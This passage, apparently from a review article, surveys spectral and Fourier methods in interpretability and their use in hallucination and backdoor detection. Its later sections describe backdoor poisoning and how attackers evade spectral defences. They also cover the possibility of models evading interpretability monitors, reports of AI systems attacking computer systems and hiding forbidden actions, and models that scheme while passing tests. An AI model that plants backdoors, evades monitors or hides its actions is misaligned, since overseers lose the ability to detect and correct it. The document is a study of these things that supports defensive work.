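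Fifteen network designs, from ordinary MLPs to a single neuron with a sine activation, learned the task for n up to 30 and k up to 4, though not in every run. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped. The jump does not seem to come from a random search finally succeeding, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million runs did.

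Barak and colleagues explain the hidden progress with a Fourier calculation. Suppose a ReLU neuron has five inputs, all with weight 1, and the target is the product of k = 2 of them. The neuron is active when most inputs are 1, so its average gradients depend on the Fourier coefficients of the five-input majority function. The coefficient is 3/8 for a relevant input (degree k − 1 = 1) and −1/8 for an irrelevant one (degree k + 1 = 3). If the loss rewards correlation with the right answer, the first step raises each relevant weight by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers each irrelevant weight by 1/16 of it.

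The difference in size between these coefficients is the Fourier gap. For fixed k, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k − 1)/2), so detecting it takes roughly n^(k − 1) examples. The weights therefore move towards the right inputs long before accuracy improves. The proof for ordinary MLPs requires special initial weights and very large batches of examples, but some networks in the experiments learned from one example at a time.

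### Why transformers struggle with sensitive functions

A parity over all input bits is much harder to learn than a sparse one. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this with average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. It equals the sum of |S| · F(S)² over all sets S of bits, so the majority of three bits has an average sensitivity of ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 3 = 1.5.

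| Function of n inputs | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Parity of all inputs | n |
| Majority | roughly proportional to √n |
| First input | 1 |
| Mean of the inputs (using squared changes) | 1/n |

Transformers can compute the full parity, and earlier researchers had built a transformer by hand that does so. Computing it is difficult because attention averages over many positions, so flipping one of n inputs usually changes the result by only about 1/n. Layer normalisation, which rescales internal vectors to a standard size, can amplify that small change, but this also amplifies small errors in the weights.

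Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility is unavoidable for long inputs. If a transformer's outputs are 1 or −1 and its weights are changed randomly, even by a tiny amount, the average squared change in the outputs is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. This bound is close to 1 for parity, which is the mean squared error of a model that always answers 0, but it falls to zero for majority as n grows.

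In experiments with 4 to 30 inputs, parity networks became more fragile as the number of inputs grew. Networks for the other three functions were orders of magnitude less fragile. When the model wrote down the parity of the inputs so far after each step, fragility stayed low even with around 300 inputs, because each step then depended on only two symbols.

The result also predicts how transformers generalise. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the table of a random function of ten inputs, the models filled in the rest with a less sensitive function. Hahn and Rofin describe this as an analogue of spectral bias. Their proof concerns the loss landscape, not the path of training, and covers only transformers without the causal masking that most language models use. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work by Vasudeva and colleagues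 that also links lower sensitivity to flatter minima for non-Boolean functions.

### Interactions between parts of a prompt

We can apply the same transform to a language model's prompt by treating each word as a switch, visible or masked. Any number the model produces, such as its score for a positive film review, is then a function of the n switches. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose the score is 1 when "never" and "fails" are both visible or both masked, and −1 when only one is visible. Neither word has any effect when we average over the other's state, so a method that scores words separately can miss both, whereas the Fourier transform puts all the power on the pair.

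A prompt of 100 words contains about 75 million groups of five, too many to test separately. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter. It uses masks that combine the 2ⁿ coefficients into a few hundred sums, so that many sums contain at most one large coefficient. It then switches selected words in every mask to identify the group behind that coefficient. The coefficient changes sign if an odd number of the selected words belong to the group. An error-correcting code recovers the whole group from the results of several such selections, and the number of selections needed grows only with the logarithm of n. For 100 words, SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs.

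On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output under new random masks up to 20% better than methods that score words or sentences separately. SPEX can fail when many groups matter. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects to this kind of check because the annotations are flat lists, which can confirm that SPEX found the right pieces of text but not that the pieces interact as it reports.

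Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. In 92.1% of cases, the model wrongly rejected the statement that you should not pull the lever. Using SPEX, they found that "pulling", "lever" and two occurrences of "trolley" together pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is consistent with the model responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, but doesn't prove that it was.

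Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a large group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. When they removed one member from a group on the list of strongest interactions, the remaining group was also on the list more than 80% of the time. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy. The total time fell by only a factor of three to five.

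Butler and colleagues then used attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B as the switches and accuracy on history questions as the output. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the power in deeper layers. Using these interactions to choose which heads to remove preserved more accuracy than scoring each head separately. Interactions may be unnecessary for a simpler goal. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched all 1,024 heads for the five most important to mathematics, using 300 evaluations and no interactions. It did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations on 96 heads, although Butler and colleagues had originally used 5,000 evaluations.

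These spectra describe input-output behaviour. Two models that give the same output for every mask have the same spectrum, even if they compute that output differently. Using heads as switches gets closer to the mechanism, but still measures only how accuracy changes when heads are off. Butler and colleagues present finding which inputs matter as a step before asking how the model computes with them.

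### Counting characters in a line

Some quantities, such as the number of characters in a line, have an order but don't wrap around. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model's input doesn't include the length of each token. The model has to count the characters so far, infer the line width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

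Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's internal vectors for each character count. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, which formed a winding curve. The similarity between vectors was high for nearby counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again at still greater distances, a pattern the researchers call ringing.

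Ringing appears when a sharp peak has to fit into few dimensions. Imagine many points on a circle, each of which should resemble only its close neighbours. The table of desired similarities is circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves. With five dimensions, the best approximation keeps a constant and the cosine and sine of the two slowest waves. For a very narrow peak, these have almost equal weight, and the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is

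(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 at 0 degrees, −0.2 at 90 degrees and 0.2 at 180 degrees. Pure waves don't fit Claude's counts perfectly, because the counts lie on an open curve and the model distinguishes large counts less finely than small ones. Still, Fourier components explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as that number of components can.

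The curve also makes comparison easy. Suppose the model stores the count i and the line width k as points on a circle with frequency ω. If an attention head rotates the count by an angle ωd before comparing the two, their similarity is

cos(ω(k − i − d))

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that shift the curve representing the character count i before comparing it with the line width k, so they attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. If a head shifts the curve by d characters, its attention score within one cycle is highest when exactly d characters remain. The output weights in modular addition use the same comparison to score candidate answers. If the counts lay on a plain number line, a head would only multiply i by k, and the product has no peak where they match. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but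 several heads with different shifts can tell them apart.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional count subspace greatly raised the loss only where the next token was a line break. In a line of 42 characters, replacing the average vector for that count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the replacement altered only those six dimensions.

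They also predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disturb the count, because some counting heads attend to that symbol, which marks positions in listings of code changes. The insertion did disturb the count, and the model predicted line breaks less accurately. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were largely related to code. These tests confirm that the model uses the count, but they alter the whole curve and don't test separate frequencies.

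*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking task on openly available models and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it does the task.

### Tracking a hidden state

A model that predicts a sequence may have to keep track of something it never observes. Researchers study this with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and emit a token at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple one that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at a random point in the cycle and sees a 1 should assign a probability of ⅔ to its being the fixed 1 and ⅓ to its being the random digit. If another 1 follows, the observer knows that the second 1 was the random digit and that a 0 comes next.

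These probabilities form the belief state η. If T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another, the update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

For a three-state process called Mess3, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its 64-dimensional internal vectors. The same fractal appeared, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence. In another process, every third bit is the XOR of the two before it, and many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's internal representations matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

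The useful spectrum here consists of the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, which gives the probabilities of moving between hidden states. Mess3 has three hidden states, and at each step it moves to each of the other two with probability x and otherwise stays put. The eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − 3x, which is repeated. The repeated eigenvalue determines how quickly a token's influence fades. With x = 0.15, it is 0.55, so the influence falls to 55% after one step and about 30% after two.

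*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found this decay in the attention weights of a trained transformer. The exact update must process tokens in order, but an attention layer handles them in parallel, so it adds a separate correction for each earlier token, weighted by the decay. These corrections produce a different fractal from the true one, and the MLP then turns it into the correct beliefs. If x is above ⅓, the eigenvalue is negative and a token's influence alternates in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so in the theory several heads must produce the alternation together.

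The circle of modular addition is a special case. If a process always moves one place round p states, the eigenvectors of its transition matrix are Fourier waves and the eigenvalues all have size 1, so old evidence never fades. Mess3 is symmetric across its three states, so its eigenvectors can also be written as waves, on three points. For most processes the eigenvectors aren't waves, but the eigenvalues still show how long evidence lasts.

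In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models not trained on such processes, giving them long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs from part of the activations with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled and random beliefs gave very low values. Targeted changes to that part of the activations left predictions about as good as before, but inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. The smallest model was weaker, and on half of the processes in two of the four families it predicted no better than a rule that uses only the last letter. The interventions show that the beliefs matter to the predictions, but they do not show that large models update them in the way Piotrowski and colleagues describe.

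Strings of random letters are also very unlike ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) instead steered one model through eight hidden states as it wrote, and tested a second model on that text. The second model's beliefs were readable but noisier than an ideal observer's. A control model that had seen the same eight states, but not the rules for moving between them, scored only about 0.08 lower in R². Much of the readable belief could therefore come from recognising the current state, without knowledge of how states change.

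Tracking several hidden variables could require storing many numbers, but *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that beliefs about two interacting agents stay separable if they start out independent. For two sets of ten states, a network could then store 20 numbers instead of 100.

### Finding the right variable

In each of these successes, researchers could label every input with the relevant variable before they looked inside the network. They knew which signs formed the parity, how many characters a line contained, or what an ideal observer would believe. They used the variable's structure to choose which spectrum to examine, whether or not the variable had a period.

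Without the right labels, Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried to understand line-breaking with probes and interventions alone. They didn't know that the model kept the character count separate from the line width, or that it stored the width only at line breaks. They also began with probes that fit a number along a single direction. Such a probe can predict the character count with an R² of 0.985, even though the model stores the count on a curve.

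The main advance came from features that a crosscoder had learned without labels. Dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when Gurnee and colleagues tested them on text with controlled widths. Finding the curve behind the features still took manual work, and the researchers call for methods that automate it.

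## Spectral methods applied to safety-relevant behaviour

Safety researchers want to know when a model is stating something false, whether someone has planted a hidden trigger in it, and whether it is deceiving its users. Spectral methods have produced detectors for the first two problems. These detectors compute a score from a network's internal values, and the score tends to be higher when something is wrong. None of the detectors described here recovers an algorithm, and most are spectral only in the linear-algebra sense, since they use eigenvalues or singular values instead of waves over input numbers.

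### Detecting false statements

Language models sometimes write fluent text that is false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucination. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 present methods for detecting it from a model's internal values. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

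*LLM Hallucination Detection*, from September 2025, uses the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to compute the discrete Fourier transform. The method works best on the last token of an answer, which Llama 3.1 8B represents with 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers. For each of the 4,096 positions, the method takes four values per layer and treats the resulting list of 128 values as a signal over time. It keeps the strength of the strongest frequency component in each list, and a small neural network classifies the result. On four sets of factual questions, the method scored between 80.7% and 86.7%. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own text, scored between 50.3% and 76.3%.

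The way the method builds these lists could create a wave by itself. The four values from each layer are the layer's output, the MLP's contribution, the running total after attention, and attention's contribution, so running totals alternate with single contributions. If the totals are usually larger, the list alternates between large and small values, which is a wave of period 2 whatever the model is writing about. The strength of that wave is the sum of the totals minus the sum of the contributions, so the transform may mostly measure how large the totals are. In the paper's experiments, the detector got worse when the largest raw value in each list replaced the transform, but that comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

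*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* starts from attention maps, which are tables of how much each token attends to itself and to earlier tokens. For each token, it takes the average attention the token receives and subtracts the attention the token gives itself. Suppose the first of three tokens attends only to itself, the second gives it 0.6 of its attention, and the third gives it 0.5. The first token receives 0.7 on average and gives itself 1, so its value is −0.3. These values are spectral in that they are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Laplacian, and computing them involves no waves. They are eigenvalues only because the matrix has zeros above its diagonal, which makes each diagonal entry an eigenvalue.

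The method sorts these values, keeps up to 100 of the largest from each head and layer, and gives them to a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. With Llama 3.1 8B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, it scored 88.9%. The same procedure scored 84.3% when applied only to each token's attention to itself. The comparison included only other attention-based features, so it is unclear how much the method improves on perplexity.

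Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, uses attention tables too, but averages the heads in each layer and makes the table symmetric, so that finding the eigenvalues takes a real calculation. The method summarises each layer's eigenvalues λ in 90 numbers. Sixty come from formulas in thermodynamics, and the other thirty are values of

g(t) = |Σ e^(−itλ)|² / n²

where n is the number of tokens. This is a Fourier transform of the list of eigenvalues, so it depends on how they are spaced.

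A simpler measure of spacing takes each pair of neighbouring gaps between eigenvalues, divides the smaller by the larger and averages the results. The average is 0.386 for eigenvalues placed independently at random and 0.536 for those of a large random symmetric matrix, which tend to keep apart. Khazem reports that the spacing for correct answers to factual questions is closer to the random-matrix pattern, while the spacing for hallucinated answers is closer to independent placement. On two sets of mathematics problems, this difference between correct and hallucinated answers was reversed.

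Across six models and six datasets, Khazem's detector averaged 76.3%, compared with 63.9% for perplexity. On the MATH-500 problems, a detector trained on Llama 3 8B averaged 84.0% when applied to five other models, while detectors trained and tested on the same model averaged 68.3%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because transfer to another model would normally lower the score. The paper also proves a lower bound on AUROC, but for the measured values the bound is at most 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

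In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) run a model on a finished text and put its internal vectors from one layer into a matrix, with one column per token. The singular values of this matrix measure how strongly the vectors extend in different directions. The score is the number of singular values that are at least 1/τ of the largest, where τ is a chosen constant. For example, if the singular values are 10, 4, 2 and 0.5 and τ = 5, the score is 3. They treat a higher score as evidence of hallucination.

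They tested three models on FAVA-Annotation, which contains texts with factual errors, and on summaries from RAGTruth, where a claim counts as hallucinated if the source document doesn't support it. AUROC was between 62.9% and 67.0% on FAVA-Annotation and between 57.3% and 61.5% on RAGTruth. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer worked best. On FAVA-Annotation, the perplexity and entropy baselines each have the same AUROC to two decimal places for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which is unlikely for two different models.

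| Detector | Test | AUROC | Simpler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform over layers | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 76.3% (perplexity) |
| Attention eigenvalues | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9% | 84.3% (self-attention) |
| Eigenvalue spacing and thermodynamics | Six models, six datasets | 76.3% | 63.9% (perplexity) |
| Singular values of hidden states | FAVA-Annotation, Vicuna 7B | 63.9% | 55.2% (entropy) |

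We can't rank the detectors from this table because the papers labelled hallucinations in different ways. One paper compared each answer's wording with a reference answer, and another used GPT-4o mini as a judge.

### Text length

Text length could explain part of these results. Raimondi and colleagues call a text hallucinated if it contains at least one hallucinated passage, and longer texts have more chances to contain one. If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of an error, a five-sentence text would contain an error 41% of the time, and a ten-sentence text 65% of the time. Their score can also rise with length, since a matrix with more columns can have more large singular values.

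Even a modest difference in text length could produce a score like the one Raimondi and colleagues report. Suppose the lengths of hallucinated and accurate texts both follow a bell curve, and hallucinated texts are half a standard deviation longer on average. A detector that measured only length would then have an AUROC of 64%. They acknowledge that their score may partly reflect length and complexity, and they leave a comparison of texts of similar length to future work.

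The other methods have similar problems with length. The attention-eigenvalue method divides the attention a token receives by the number of tokens that could attend to it, which removes one effect of length. But its features still depend on length, because the 100th-largest eigenvalue is near the bottom of the list in a text of 110 tokens and in the top fifth in a text of 500. Khazem warns that the spacing statistics become noisy for answers shorter than about 16 tokens. The Fourier method uses only the internal vector of an answer's last token, but that vector could still encode the answer's length. Neither the Fourier paper nor the attention-eigenvalue paper includes the easy baseline of a classifier given only the length.

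### Hidden triggers in training data

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern such as a small coloured patch to some training images and gives those images a wrong label. The trained network then gives the attacker's label to images with the pattern but behaves normally on others. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed using the network's internal vectors to find the poisoned images. For each label, they find the direction in which the images' vectors vary most around their average, and score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction. They then remove the images with the highest scores and retrain the network.

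To see why this can work, suppose that clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction and that the trigger shifts an image's vector by a distance d. If a share ε of the images is poisoned, the variance along the shift is

1 + ε(1 − ε)d²

With 5% poison and d = 6, the variance along the shift is 2.7, so the shift is the direction of greatest variation. Poisoned images then score about 33 on average and clean ones about 1. With d = 1, the variance is only 1.05, and the poison is almost undetectable. In most of Tran and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, retraining almost eliminated the backdoor.

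The method can also fail when the shift is large, because clean images may vary even more in some other direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by estimating how the clean images vary with statistics that a small amount of poison can't distort much. It then rescales the vectors so that this variation is equal in every direction, which makes the poison stand out again.

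Attackers can reduce the shift between poisoned and clean vectors. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) added the trigger to some images but kept their correct labels. Training then did less to separate images with the trigger from the rest, so poisoned and clean vectors overlapped. Their attacks got past several defences that rely on this separation, including the one by Tran and colleagues.

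The Fourier approach to triggers has a similar weakness. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) examined the frequency content of the images themselves and found that many triggers add unusual high-frequency detail. They also designed smooth triggers without this detail. All of these defences check for unusual images or vectors. They don't reveal how the network recognises a trigger or how that recognition changes its answer, so an attacker can remove the anomaly they detect and keep the backdoor.

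### Deception

A detector of false statements may not detect deception. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) say a system deceives when its signal leads someone to a false belief and the person acts on that belief in a way that benefits the system. They say hallucination brings the system no such benefit and reflects a lack of ability, while deception often appears as abilities grow. All four hallucination detectors were developed on labels for false or unsupported text, so their scores are not evidence that they would detect deception. *LLM Hallucination Detection* compares its method to human lie detection, but its labels only record whether an answer resembles the reference answer.

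Raimondi and colleagues come closest to the relevant distinction. They suggest that when a model reads a false claim and has information that contradicts it, its internal vectors represent both the claim and the conflict, which adds directions. To test this, they asked each model whether the texts contained hallucinations, then dropped the hallucinated texts that the model did not identify. For Llama 3 8B, AUROC rose from 67.0% to 72.5%, on 118 texts. This fits their explanation, but the model was reading texts supplied by the dataset. A test for deception would need statements that the model produced itself, with evidence that it represented them as false and had something to gain by making them.

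Methods for detecting deception may also be vulnerable to evasion. Chen and colleagues warn that models may learn to manipulate or avoid interpretability tools. Khazem acknowledges that someone with access to a model's internals could optimise its false outputs to have the eigenvalue statistics of correct answers.

### Why a detector is weaker evidence than a dissection

Fourier analysis suits modular addition because of a symmetry that layers lack. Shifting the 128-value signal by one place would mix up different operations, with no matching change in the answer. The transform also treats the last layer as adjacent to the first. Tokens lack this symmetry too, since shifting the words of a sentence usually destroys its meaning. Eigenvalue methods avoid imposing a false order on the tokens, but only by discarding the information about which token is which.

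Understanding a mechanism also allows specific predictions. Nanda and colleagues could identify the step that combines two angles, remove the frequencies it uses and watch the network fail. A hallucination score doesn't identify the step that went wrong or predict which false answer the model will give. None of the four papers' main experiments changed the measured spectrum inside a model to test whether its answers became more or less accurate, so they show only an association between the spectrum and accuracy. Fu and colleagues similarly found Fourier spikes in embeddings from which remainders couldn't be read.

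*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) has the same limitation. This thesis tracks the eigenvalues of a model's activations as it generates text, compares them with those expected from pure noise and gives the results to a small recurrent network. Each eigenvalue measures how much the activations vary in one direction. Later layers might ignore that direction, so the eigenvalues alone don't justify Ettori's description of the structured part of the spectrum as carrying "causal information".

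Without a mechanism, it is also hard to predict where a detector will stop working. The attention-eigenvalue paper trained its detector on TriviaQA and tested it on other sets of questions:

| Tested on | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | HaluEval | SQuAD | CoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 88.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 70.2% | 52.2% |

The detector did barely better than guessing on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. A detector trained on TruthfulQA scored 82.9%, so the attention tables do contain a signal, but it differs from the one the first detector learned. Some of the drop may be due to TruthfulQA's small size (817 questions) and unbalanced labels. The reversal in Khazem's mathematics results is a similar problem, because a user would need to know the type of task to tell whether a high score is good or bad.

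A detector can be useful even if no one can explain why it works, as long as it is accurate enough on the texts people apply it to. In the best result from Raimondi and colleagues, the detector caught 18% of hallucinated texts with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. If 100 of 1,000 texts were hallucinated, it would flag 18 of them along with about 45 accurate ones. That helps somewhat in deciding which texts to check first, but the detector isn't accurate enough to block texts automatically.

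### What the modular-arithmetic work is worth for safety

Nanda and colleagues presented their network as a demonstration that researchers can fully reverse-engineer a trained network. When a commenter called the original post by Nanda and Lieberum some of the most significant alignment work in years, Nanda disagreed. In a later review of the post, he said he was proud of it, mainly because it showed that "mechanistic interpretability is actually possible" by taking a trained network and finding an algorithm in it that nobody expected. He also thought the work had drawn people into the field, although he noted that many of its citations only acknowledge that the field exists.

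Nanda also thinks people overrate the specific findings. He describes the techniques as "super specific" to modular addition and not very useful on real models. He considers grokking a fragile state that needs particular settings and many repetitions of the same data, so it may be a misleading picture of how language models learn. He warns that even a one-layer language model is much harder to interpret than the modular-addition network. He sees little further value in taking apart small algorithmic networks just to prove it can be done.

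He hoped the findings would be relevant to how language models add. Researchers have since found waves in language models, which partly supports that hope, but the modular-addition algorithm didn't predict the decimal periods or the neurons that follow partial rules.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have since moved away from complete accounts of mechanisms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Nanda, Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, with measurable progress on each. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he was influenced partly by Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

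Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to break models into understandable components and describe how these work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Investigators also need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions.

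Lindsey says that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable. One tool for this, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in a layer's activity affect the output, averages these effects over many texts and uses the result to read out the concepts at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that groups similar activations before averaging and gives less weight to groups that produce poor readings. It more reliably reveals the intermediate results in a model's reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

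Some researchers still want complete accounts. Leo Gao of OpenAI made the case for them in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), shortly after the DeepMind post. He argued that knowing the mechanism is especially valuable when several explanations fit a model's behaviour, as they would if the model were secretly scheming. A model that shares its developers' aims may give the same answers in tests as one that is waiting for a chance to act differently.

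Research on small networks and arithmetic supports Gao's argument, because it includes cases where a plausible reading of a representation was wrong. From the output of a tool that reads out concepts, one could reasonably conclude that Llama 3.1 8B counts months on its month circle. Feucht and colleagues ruled this out only by swapping intermediate results between tasks. The two early descriptions of permutation networks also missed differences between the networks, which came to light later when attempted proofs failed. Safety monitors could contain similar mistakes, and checking the monitors against more examples of the same kind might not reveal them.

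This is a good argument for mechanistic accounts, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce them for a frontier model in time to be useful. Stander and colleagues study networks with a single hidden layer, and even there they call it "incredibly difficult" to be confident in their conclusions. The teams that changed course are responding to risks from models already in use, and a partial tool now may be more useful against those risks than a complete explanation years later.

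Small networks could still be used to test the tools for that work. Researchers know in unusual detail how some modular-addition networks reach their answers, so they could check whether a new read-out method finds the intermediate results that one of these networks uses. They can't run this check on a frontier model, because nobody knows in advance which intermediate results the method should find.
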